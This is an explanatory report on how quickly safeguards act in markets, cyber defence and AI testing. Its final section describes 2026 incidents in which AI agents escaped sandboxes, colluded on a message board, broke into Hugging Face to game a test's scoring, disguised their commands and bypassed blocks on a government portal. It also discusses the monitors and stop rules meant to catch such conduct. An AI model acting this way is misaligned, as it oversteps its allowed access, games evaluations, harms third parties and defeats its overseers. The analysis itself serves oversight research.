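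Price bands limit how far a single stock's price can suddenly move in either direction. The Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes how they work. Computers take the stock's average price over the previous five minutes and normally set the band at 5 per cent either side for large companies and 10 per cent for most others. If the average for a large company's stock is $25, nobody may trade it below $23.75 or above $26.25. If the best offer to sell falls to $23.75, trading in the stock pauses unless traders accept or withdraw the offer within 15 seconds.

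In 2025 stocks and funds reached the edge of a band 97,195 times, but only 10,763 pauses followed, about 43 on an average trading day. The short wait before a pause therefore keeps many brief gaps in trading from triggering one.

Because the bands move with the price, they respond to how fast it falls rather than how far. A stock that fell steadily by 1 per cent a minute would stay about 2.5 per cent below its five-minute average, well inside a 5 per cent band. After half an hour it would have lost 26 per cent without a pause. This design is sensible if the fall reflects real news, since the bands exist to prevent wild prices, not to keep prices up.

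Pre-trade limits apply before an order reaches the exchange. The SEC requires brokers to block orders that would exceed the broker's own capital limits, have unreasonable prices or sizes, or appear to be duplicates. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Certification is weak protection by itself, because Knight's chief executive signed a certification less than five months before the disaster. The European Union goes further and requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch.

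The rules for market-wide halts leave officials no choice about whether to stop trading, but officials can keep markets closed for longer. Sidley explains that the SEC can suspend trading in one security for up to ten days, or in the whole market for up to 90 days if it notifies the president, who can block the suspension.

When a pause ends, the exchange that lists the stock normally holds an auction. It collects buy and sell orders and looks for the price at which the most shares can trade. The auction matters as much as the length of the pause, because reopening with only a few orders could produce another extreme price.

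### What happened in 2015 and 2020

Price bands had their hardest test on 24 August 2015, when worries about China drove American shares down sharply at the opening. Exchanges paused trading in 471 stocks and funds a total of 1,278 times, about 30 times the daily average for 2025. Some exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares but trade like a single share, fell by more than 30 per cent although their holdings had fallen much less.

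The pauses contributed to the problem, because a safeguard that works well for one stock can cause trouble when it acts on hundreds at once. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds, but they could not easily do this when many of those shares were not trading. Some funds also reopened too low, hit the upper limit of their price bands as they recovered, and paused again. The exchanges later changed their auctions to give buyers and sellers more time to meet, and other trading venues must now wait for the listing exchange to reopen a stock before trading it.

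The market-wide halts were triggered on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, each time after the S&P 500 fell 7 per cent as the coronavirus pandemic spread. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* reports that more than 28 per cent of listed stocks were also paused individually that month, compared with 1.4 per cent in January.

The halts did not end the selling, and on three of the four days the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. But investors had good reasons to sell, so it is fairer to judge the halts by whether trading became more orderly afterwards. The World Federation of Exchanges found that, on average, prices were steadier and selling pressure was lower after the halts. However, the federation is the exchanges' own trade body and may not be neutral, and nobody can know how the same days would have gone without a halt.

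At the SEC's request, the exchanges studied the four halts in the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The SEC then made the rules permanent in March 2022, in its *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022). Exchanges must now take part in tests of the system and, according to the SEC, report to it after every halt.

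### China and the magnet effect

China introduced its own market-wide halt on 1 January 2016. A fall of 5 per cent in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 per cent closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first day of trading, the index reached both thresholds. On 7 January it fell 5 per cent within about a quarter of an hour. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7 per cent within a minute or two, and the market closed before 10 a.m. Regulators suspended the system that evening.

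Many people blamed the magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it begins and so bring it about. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994. A simple calculation shows when the rush makes sense. Let *p* be the chance that the market will close before a trader can sell in the normal way. Selling early is worthwhile if

*p* × cost of being shut in > cost of selling in a hurry

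Suppose a hurried sale costs a trader 1 per cent of the shares' value, and being stuck with the shares overnight would cost 4 per cent. The trader should then sell as soon as the chance of a closure passes 25 per cent. These sales push the index closer to the threshold, which raises the chance of a closure for everyone else. If the halt lasts only 15 minutes and being stuck costs half a per cent, a hurried sale isn't worthwhile even when a halt is certain.

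China's thresholds were so close together that they gave traders a strong reason to rush to sell. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would stop them from trading until the next day. In the United States, the gap between the first halt and a closure is 13 percentage points. The early American system had a similar weakness. On 27 October 1997, trading stopped for half an hour after the Dow fell 350 points, or 4.5 per cent. Prices fell rapidly when trading resumed, and the market closed for the day once the Dow was down 550 points.

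The magnet effect was probably not the only cause in China. The currency was weakening, and investors expected large shareholders to start selling when a ban on such sales ended that week. Shares might have fallen sharply without any halt, though probably not by two percentage points in two minutes.

Studies elsewhere have found different results for different kinds of limit. Research on Taiwan, which then limited a share's daily move to 7 per cent, found that prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit, but only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower one. The World Federation of Exchanges found no magnet effect in March 2020, when traders tended to hold back just before the halts. But three of those four halts began within minutes of the opening, so traders had little time to rush. The evidence is consistent with the calculation above, in that short halts with widely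 spaced thresholds seem much less likely to cause a rush than a limit that can keep traders from exiting their positions for the rest of the day.

### Trading at night and trading with AI

American exchanges are about to extend trading to 23 hours a day, five days a week. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets out temporary price bands for the hours between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., due to start on 6 December 2026. The exchanges will base the bands on the official close and the last standard-size trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20 per cent below the lower of these two prices, and the upper band is 20 per cent above the higher. If a stock closes at $50 and the last such trade is at $55, it can move between $40 and $66 overnight.

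Trading will not pause automatically when a stock hits one of these bands. The listing exchange can call a halt if it thinks one is necessary, which would last until the night session ends. This leaves the decision to a person, at an hour when few people are watching. But an automatic five-minute pause would probably achieve little at 3 a.m., because a pause helps only if more buyers or sellers arrive during it. The exchanges plan to replace these rules once they have collected evidence from overnight trading.

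Regulators also worry that AI could make sudden falls more common. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using similar models might all sell at once. It added that a trading model might learn that it profits from market stress and act in ways that make stress more likely. Existing price bands would still apply, since they respond to prices regardless of who or what is trading. But they might help less if the same models placed the same orders again after each pause. In the simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, flash crashes also become more likely as fast traders outnumber investors who trade on a company's underlying value.

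### When a pause works

A trading halt has to cover every market where people can trade the same asset. In 2010, the futures market stopped for five seconds while Accenture's shares kept falling elsewhere, to one cent. US shares trade on more than a dozen exchanges, but common rules and shared price data now let all of them stop together. Where no operator or regulator can stop all trading, a halt in one market mainly moves the selling to another.

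The trigger also has to be something a computer can measure at once. Price is ideal, like the pressure readings that shut down a reactor, because the exchange already records it and nobody needs to know why it is falling. But the trigger must also suit the kind of fault it is meant to catch. Price bands could not identify Knight's orders as mistakes, but a limit on the firm's total position would have revealed the problem almost immediately.

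Finally, waiting must do little harm. Investors still own their shares during a 15-minute halt, and most lose little by trading later, although someone who urgently needs cash may suffer. A circuit breaker for AI development would need an equally good trigger and a way to stop that does as little harm. China's experience suggests that participants will otherwise rush to finish before the halt begins.

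## Cyber defence: attacks that spread before people can respond

An exchange can stop trading while people work out what has gone wrong, but people who defend computer networks can only disconnect the parts they control, and some attacks spread too fast for them to do even that. The best-measured example is still a 2003 worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help.

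### Slammer: doubling every 8.5 seconds

The Slammer worm began spreading just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructed its growth from traffic recorded on several networks. In the first minute, the number of infected computers doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable computers on the internet, and it infected at least 75,000 in total.

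Suppose an administrator could notice the worm, understand it and block it in five minutes, which would be extremely fast.

300 seconds ÷ 8.5 seconds ≈ 35 doublings

Thirty-five doublings would turn one infected computer into 34 billion, so the worm must have run out of targets much sooner. Going from one computer to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, or 2 minutes and 18 seconds at the initial pace. Slammer took longer because its own traffic clogged the networks and more and more of its attempts reached computers it had already infected. Even so, most of the damage was probably done within five minutes. At the initial pace, defenders would have had to stop the worm within 85 seconds to keep the total to about 1,000 computers.

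People have much more time to respond to a slower worm. The number of computers infected by Code Red in 2001 doubled about every 37 minutes, so it would have grown by only about 10 per cent during a five-minute response.

Many network operators began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. This was easy because few essential services used the same network port, and it relieved the congestion. But Moore and colleagues found that blocking did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable computer was already infected. They concluded that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic. Slammer carried no destructive code, but the disruption led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

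Administrators had about six months to protect their systems before the Slammer attack. Microsoft had released a patch by July 2002, and anyone who had installed it did not need to respond to the worm.

### Time to patch and time to contain an intruder

Defenders therefore have two windows. The patching window runs from the disclosure of a flaw until attackers exploit it. The containment window runs from an intruder's first access until the attack spreads or the intruder steals something. For Slammer, the patching window was six months and the containment window was a few minutes.

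Attackers now start exploiting many flaws before a patch is available, leaving defenders no time to patch first. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives figures from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In 2018, attackers began exploiting a flaw an average of 63 days after its patch came out. In 2024, they began one day before the patch, and in 2025 about seven days before it.

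These averages cover only exploited flaws and can hide a lot of variation. If attackers exploited half the flaws 30 days before the patch and the other half 16 days after it, the average would also be minus seven days, but quick patching would still prevent every attack on the second half. A patch also helps after the first attacks. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the July 2025 patches, and three more did so afterwards.

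Most organisations install patches too slowly to benefit fully from them. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports on a study by the telecoms company Verizon of more than 13,000 organisations. The median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. Organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws on the US government's list of those already under attack, down from 38 per cent, partly because the median organisation had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11. Attacks start 16 days after a patch is released, so an organisation that takes 43 days to patch finishes 27 days after attacks begin.

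Defenders often have even less time to contain an attack. CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software, reports that in 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first computer they entered to others, and that the fastest took 27 seconds.

In some attacks, one criminal group breaks in and passes the access to another. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. But Help Net Security notes that only 9 per cent of investigations involved a hand-off, and the second group does not always act at once; in one case, it waited about 70 minutes.

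Victims usually take far longer than this to notice an intruder. The median time to detection in Mandiant's 2025 investigations was 14 days, with a median of about nine days when the victim found the intruder and 25 when an outsider did.

14 days ÷ 29 minutes ≈ 700

The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different companies and incidents. Mandiant's figures also include spies, who try to stay hidden and went undiscovered for a median of 122 days. Defenders can still prevent theft or save their backups after an intruder has reached a second computer, but faster decisions do not help until someone detects the intruder. Some intruders stayed for nearly 400 days. By then, an organisation that keeps its logs for the usual 90 days has lost the record of how they got in.

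### What changed in autumn 2026

AI does not explain most of these figures. Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that Verizon's data predate the surge in the use of AI to search for flaws.

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's finding that agents work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly, learn from failed attempts immediately and cost little to run. But the agency said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although later tools may be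 quieter.

Three weeks earlier, officials had given a somewhat different account. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers were fixing record numbers of flaws, with more than a thousand in the Linux kernel in a single month, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Both accounts could be true if the agents were mostly finding old weaknesses, such as forgotten access keys, rather than the newly patched flaws.

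Attackers' persistence can matter as much as their speed, because an old weakness becomes much more dangerous when they never stop searching. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company takes six months to find and delete a forgotten key. If attackers have a 1 per cent chance of finding it each month, they will find it before the company deletes it about 6 per cent of the time. If agents raise the monthly chance to 30 per cent, that figure rises to 88 per cent, even though the company works as fast as before.

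Some experts dispute that the speed is new. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) points out that WannaCry, a ransomware worm from 2017, spread between networks by itself and reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers. The objection is fair, and Slammer supports it. But an agent can try many different weaknesses and adjust when one attempt fails, whereas a worm repeats the attack its programmer gave it. AI has probably done more to let more people attack quickly and persistently than to raise the top speed of attacks. These attackers chose their targets, unlike the AI developers whose own agents broke into real systems during tests that summer.

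### Acting first and checking afterwards

Security software already takes some defensive steps without human approval. It can isolate a computer by cutting every connection except the one the security team uses, or limit traffic from a suspicious source.

Suppose an alert appears 25 minutes before an intruder moves from one computer to a second. An analyst opens the alert after 10 minutes, checks it for 15, waits 5 for a manager's approval and takes 2 to disconnect the first computer. The response takes 32 minutes, which is 7 minutes too long. If software isolates the computer as soon as the alert appears, the analyst can check it afterwards. If the alarm is false, the computer's user loses about half an hour of work.

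In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes a way to keep people responsible for such steps. An accountable person decides beforehand which actions the software may take and within what limits. Ghanem calls this an action envelope. Each action must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. The software then acts immediately, a supervisor can stop it, and people audit a sample of its actions later. The software must wait for approval before acting outside the envelope. If waiting would take too long, it may not act at all.

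The table gives some of Ghanem's limits.

| Action | May the software act without asking? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Rank and combine alerts | Yes | The software changes nothing on the network |
| Block a source or limit its traffic | Yes, under supervision | The restriction expires automatically |
| Isolate a working server | Yes, under supervision | Staff have tested automatic restoration; otherwise a person must approve |
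| Switch off a security control | No | A person always decides |
| Change the envelope | No | A person always decides |

This combines delegation in advance with a human on the loop. It avoids the long approval queues that lead people to approve actions without checking them. Ghanem predicts that, when there are many actions, auditing a sample will catch more mistakes than approving each one. This is plausible, but the paper reports no experiment testing it.

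Whether an action is reversible also depends on which machine it affects. Isolating an office laptop is a nuisance, but isolating the server that holds a hospital's prescriptions could harm patients before anyone reconnects it, even if reconnecting takes one click. Sensible limits on the software would therefore exclude some machines from automatic isolation and cap how many others it can isolate in an hour, so that one bad rule cannot shut down the whole organisation.

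Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, summarises why Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, doubts that defenders can automate as freely as attackers. An attacker's program can detect whether a break-in worked, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. Automated defences act on systems that people are using, often without a clear sign of success, and a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Chismon suggests judging each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

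The NCSC is nevertheless developing defences that rely on AI agents, which Futurescot describes as detecting and containing breaches at machine speed. Chismon says such systems are not ready to be relied on, which is a good reason to start with a few actions that are predictable and easy to undo, such as limiting a source's traffic for ten minutes. Repairs that an agent chooses for itself on a live network are hard to predict and hard to undo.

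### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

The largest demonstration of Chismon's point was a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. Its software runs deep inside Windows, where it can watch for attacks, and the company frequently sends it new instructions for recognising them. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out instructions that required 21 pieces of data, but the software supplied only 20. Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing one.

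CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, after 78 minutes. By then it had reached enough computers to crash about 8.5 million, according to Microsoft's estimate.

8.5 million ÷ 78 minutes ≈ 109,000 computers per minute

That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but more than a hundred times as many as Moore and colleagues counted for Slammer. Many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

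Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it, but did little for those that had already crashed. Many could not stay on long enough to download a correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time, often by hand. About ten days passed before CrowdStrike said that roughly 99 per cent of its Windows customers' software was running again. Anyone who treats an action as reversible should therefore check that they can still undo it on a machine that will not start.

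CrowdStrike had tested the attack-recognition instructions with an automatic checker, but the checker was also faulty and passed them. The company already released new versions of its main software gradually, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it sent the instructions to everyone at once because they were meant to counter new threats quickly.

After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing these instructions in stages too. A small group of computers receives them first, and the company checks for problems before sending them to larger groups. Customers also have more control over when their computers receive the instructions. If the first group had contained 1 per cent of the computers that crashed, and CrowdStrike had stopped there, the fault would have hit 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

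Releasing updates in stages delays protection during a real attack. If each update waits half an hour after reaching the first group, the other 99 per cent of computers go without the new protection for slightly longer than the 29 minutes an average criminal needs to spread. A shorter wait might have been enough in July 2024, because the computers crashed almost immediately, but it would not catch a fault that takes a day to appear. A company could keep a faster route for emergencies, if a named person has to authorise its use and the update still goes to a few test machines first.

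### Official deadlines and measured times

Governments have shortened their deadlines as attacks have become faster. On 10 June 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer less urgent ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, agencies have three days to deal with the most dangerous flaws and must check for signs of an intrusion.

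According to the Taiwanese news report *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026), CISA's order sets the deadline for fixing a flaw based on whether the system faces the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control the attack gives them. Agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within 3 days, and the rest within 14 days, within 60 days or at the system's next upgrade. They have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to comply fully with the order.

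The European Union's NIS2 directive gives organisations in important sectors 24 hours to send a first warning of a significant incident and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has set the same two deadlines for manufacturers that learn of attacks exploiting flaws in their products. A 2022 US law sets a 72-hour reporting limit for critical infrastructure, but it binds companies only once CISA's final rule takes effect.

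| Task | Official deadline | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the most dangerous flaws | 3 days, for US federal agencies | Median of 43 days to patch fully; attacks begin 7 days before the patch, on average |
| Contain an intruder | None in these rules | 29 minutes until the intruder spreads, on average |
| Report an incident | 24 hours for a first warning in the EU | Median of 14 days to discover the intrusion |

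The three-day limit requires agencies to act about 14 times faster than the median organisation in Verizon's study, but it is still too slow when attackers exploit a flaw before the patch exists. The check for intruders is therefore as important as the deadline, because a patch stops new break-ins through the flaw but does not remove attackers who are already inside. Agencies can also meet the deadline by taking the affected system off the internet, which is often faster than patching and easier to undo.

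CISA can shorten the deadline further in an emergency. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, reports that CISA issued an order on Tuesday 27 October 2026 giving agencies two days to address flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

Short deadlines leave less time for testing, and the CrowdStrike outage showed that an untested change can crash computers on a large scale. Deferring minor flaws is the best part of the order because it frees staff for urgent ones. Suppose 60 patches arrive at once, 6 of them urgent, and a team can test and install 5 a day. If the team works in order of arrival, an urgent patch may wait 12 days. If it starts with the urgent ones, it finishes all 6 on the second day without testing any of them less carefully. Putting urgent patches first will matter more if the number of flaws keeps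 growing, and The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that the NCSC expects a surge of urgent updates.

Agencies may miss the new deadlines. CISA's previous order also set deadlines, but according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, it did not penalise agencies that missed them. The new order also does not apply to private companies. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* says CISA only encourages them to follow it.

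The reporting deadlines can help the authorities warn the next victim, but they cannot help contain an attack on the first, because the average intruder needs only about half an hour to spread and the first warning is not due for 24 hours. Those 24 hours begin only when an organisation becomes aware of the incident, so a victim that takes the median 14 days to notice can meet the deadline by sending its first warning on day 15. Finding intruders twice as fast would bring that warning forward by a week, compared with half a day if the deadline were cut to 12 hours.

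## AI agents in 2026: incidents noticed after the fact

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks independently on a user's behalf (Global Issues, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance*, 2026). In July 2026, agents that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Once they could run commands there, they gained control of large parts of its systems in less than 13 hours. OpenAI staff had seen agents evading their restrictions about six weeks earlier, but the company realised that its agents were responsible for the break-in only after Hugging Face had ended it and announced it.

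### From the first message to the break-in

OpenAI was training new models and testing how well they could attack software. Many of the agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they reached the internet and one another through a shared service that supplied them with software.

Most of the dates in the table come from OpenAI's August technical report. The date Hugging Face cut the agents off comes from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which summarises Hugging Face's own account.

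| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message on the shared service, asking for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet and write a file to Hugging Face |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and the forbidden internet access |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out the service, and staff rebuild it |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
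| 11 July | Agents obtain passwords from Hugging Face's systems and later run commands there |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible |

The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board. Their staff closed the security holes they had found, and the tests resumed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its own data.

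The United Nations' scientific panel on AI studied the case in September. Drawing on its findings, Rosenbacke and colleagues write that engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files. At 30 seconds each, one person would need almost 15 weeks of full-time work to read them all.

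70,000 × 30 seconds ≈ 583 hours

The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they found often unreliable.

The attack grew out of an attempt to pass a test of 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks mentioned on the message board. METR found that agents had already worked out how to produce the answers by cheating. But the agents wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check their method, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that system worked.

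METR's investigation did not cover how OpenAI handled the incident, so the account of what staff noticed and when relies largely on the company's own statements. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* stresses that the review was brief and not meant to be a full investigation of the causes.

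### How much time OpenAI had

The length of the decision window depends on which sign staff could first have acted on. They had about six weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems if it was the activity they saw in late May, and just over five days if it was the security incident that OpenAI opened on 5 July.

OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. But the signs were probably less clear in May than they are in hindsight. Agents often take forbidden shortcuts, and METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A team that saw an agent leaving messages might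 easily have taken it for another shortcut.

OpenAI also had software that looks for signs of misconduct in the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. A day would have been ample time to stop a test.

Once the agents had a way in, people had much less time. On 11 July, Hugging Face's passwords appeared on the message board only 26 minutes after data first leaked from its systems. On 19 July, OpenAI's alert went off at 12:03 UTC, but agents were still taking over parts of its own systems at 16:50. Staff spent the first hours of 20 July removing 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and closing 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

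### Three more late discoveries

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics portal. AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* says the agent bypassed repeated blocks, read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, but is not known to have accessed anyone's personal Medicare information. The government did not learn of the breach until September, at least 75 days later, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

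In July, a model made by Anthropic sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and other press reports say that the police objected to the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. The agent was not acting especially fast, and one false tip is easy to withdraw if somebody knows about it.

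OpenAI's public disclosure led Anthropic to find other incidents. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic then scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests, which it already had on file. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained access to the working systems of real organisations.

A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had only about a 3 per cent chance of including any of the four.

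1 − (1 − 1,000 ÷ 141,000)⁴ ≈ 2.8%

Auditing a sample, as Ghanem proposed for security software, works well for common mistakes, but finding rare and serious ones requires searching every record.

The table compares the four cases. A dash means that these accounts give no date.

| Incident | Event | First signal | Recognition | Stopping | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Late May | 20 July | 13 July, by Hugging Face | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
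| Medicare portal | 18 June | 18 June, when the portal blocked the agent | — | — | September, to the government |
| False police tip | July | — | About two months later | — | 9 October, to the public |
| Claude's break-ins during tests | — | — | After 21 July | — | — |

### Monitoring and the power to stop a run

Automated monitoring speeds up detection, which was the slowest step in all four cases. OpenAI now requires it whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. The main evidence that it works is OpenAI's finding that its monitors would have caught the July attack. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using lessons from that attack, and the next attack may look different.

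Agents may also interfere with the records that monitors depend on. METR found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, agents disguised some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale. The UN panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), warns that today's safeguards may fail once agents can understand and plan around them.

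People still have to assess an alert and decide what to do. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A response time of about an hour would have been too slow to keep Hugging Face's passwords off the message board on 11 July. But the agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's systems 11 hours after the passwords appeared there, so a pause could still have prevented most of the damage.

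The rule is sensible because staff no longer have to understand a problem before they act. At Knight Capital, engineers searched for the fault while the computers kept trading. If staff pause a test by mistake, they lose some research time but can restart it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert.

Someone needs clear authority to stop a run, and OpenAI says it is clarifying who can do that and who can approve a restart. Authority over restarts may matter more, since staff interrupted the agents in early July but let the tests resume before anyone understood what had caused the outage. A person who had to approve the restart could have asked whether other teams had seen anything similar.

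Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to name the person who can stop a system, give the date the arrangement took effect, and publish figures such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. They regard a stop authority that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact". OpenAI has partly met this standard. It stopped the runs in July, blocked the test and paused some training of its newest models, at what it calls significant cost, but its August announcement did not name the people with this authority. It is also easier to stop a run after a public scandal than in response to a puzzling message like the one in May.

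### Limiting what agents can do before anyone notices

Another remedy, limiting an agent's access to the files and systems it needs for its task, reduces the harm from late discovery. Such limits held in some places during the July attack. One agent got temporary access to a Hugging Face machine, for example, but the system blocked its attempts to read more widely. Elsewhere, agents found passwords that gave them far more access.

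Ordinary safeguards also seem to help. OpenAI later tested how often its models try to compromise the systems around them, and found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, there would have been about 7 instead of 700. Seven might still have been enough, since one agent set up the main message board and another found the first Hugging Face passwords.

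Anthropic went further after finding its own incidents and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). This should prevent the simplest accidents, such as an agent filling in a real police form. But many of OpenAI's agents were not supposed to have internet access either. Dubach sums up what went wrong: "An allowed dependency became an Internet path." A ban works only if it covers every service the agents can use, including those that connect to the internet for other reasons. A ban also makes tests less realistic, so a company may learn less about how its agents will behave in ordinary use.

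An expiry date ends an agent's run or its access after a set time unless a person renews it. This helps when nobody is watching, because the agent stops by default. METR's account provides some indirect evidence for this. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, though METR does not know why so many ended then.

The expiry date also has to cover whatever the agents leave behind. On 13 July, agents stole a digital key from the shared service at OpenAI. Six days later, agents running a different model found the key and used it to make themselves administrators. If OpenAI had replaced its keys every day, the stolen one would have been useless by then. The message board also let new agents continue the work of agents whose runs had ended.

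None of these limits is likely to be enough on its own. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect similar incidents as agents become more capable, even with better security.

### Microsoft's draft rules for its models

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published on 14 September, says that models must never resist correction or shutdown, expand their task without permission, adopt goals nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), models must also fail a task rather than work around the rules.

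Accepting shutdown helps only after someone has noticed a problem and ordered the model to stop. The rule about failing a task could have prevented the OpenAI and Medicare incidents even if nobody had been watching, because a model that follows it stops on its own when it meets a barrier.

It is much less clear whether developers can get models to follow the rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Anthropic's published rules already prohibited Claude from resisting shutdown, yet in most of the incidents Anthropic reported in October, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

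OpenAI's agents were also inconsistent. Some refused to join the attack after recognising it as unethical. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI is now training models to distrust such instructions and rewarding them for reporting that a task is impossible. The rewards address the main cause of the July attack, but OpenAI has not yet shown how well they work in new situations.

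### Deadlines that start at discovery

Governments now require AI developers to report serious incidents. The table gives the rules as they stand in December 2026.

| Law | Deadline | When the clock starts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | When the developer discovers the incident | In force |
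| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | When the developer learns of the incident | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
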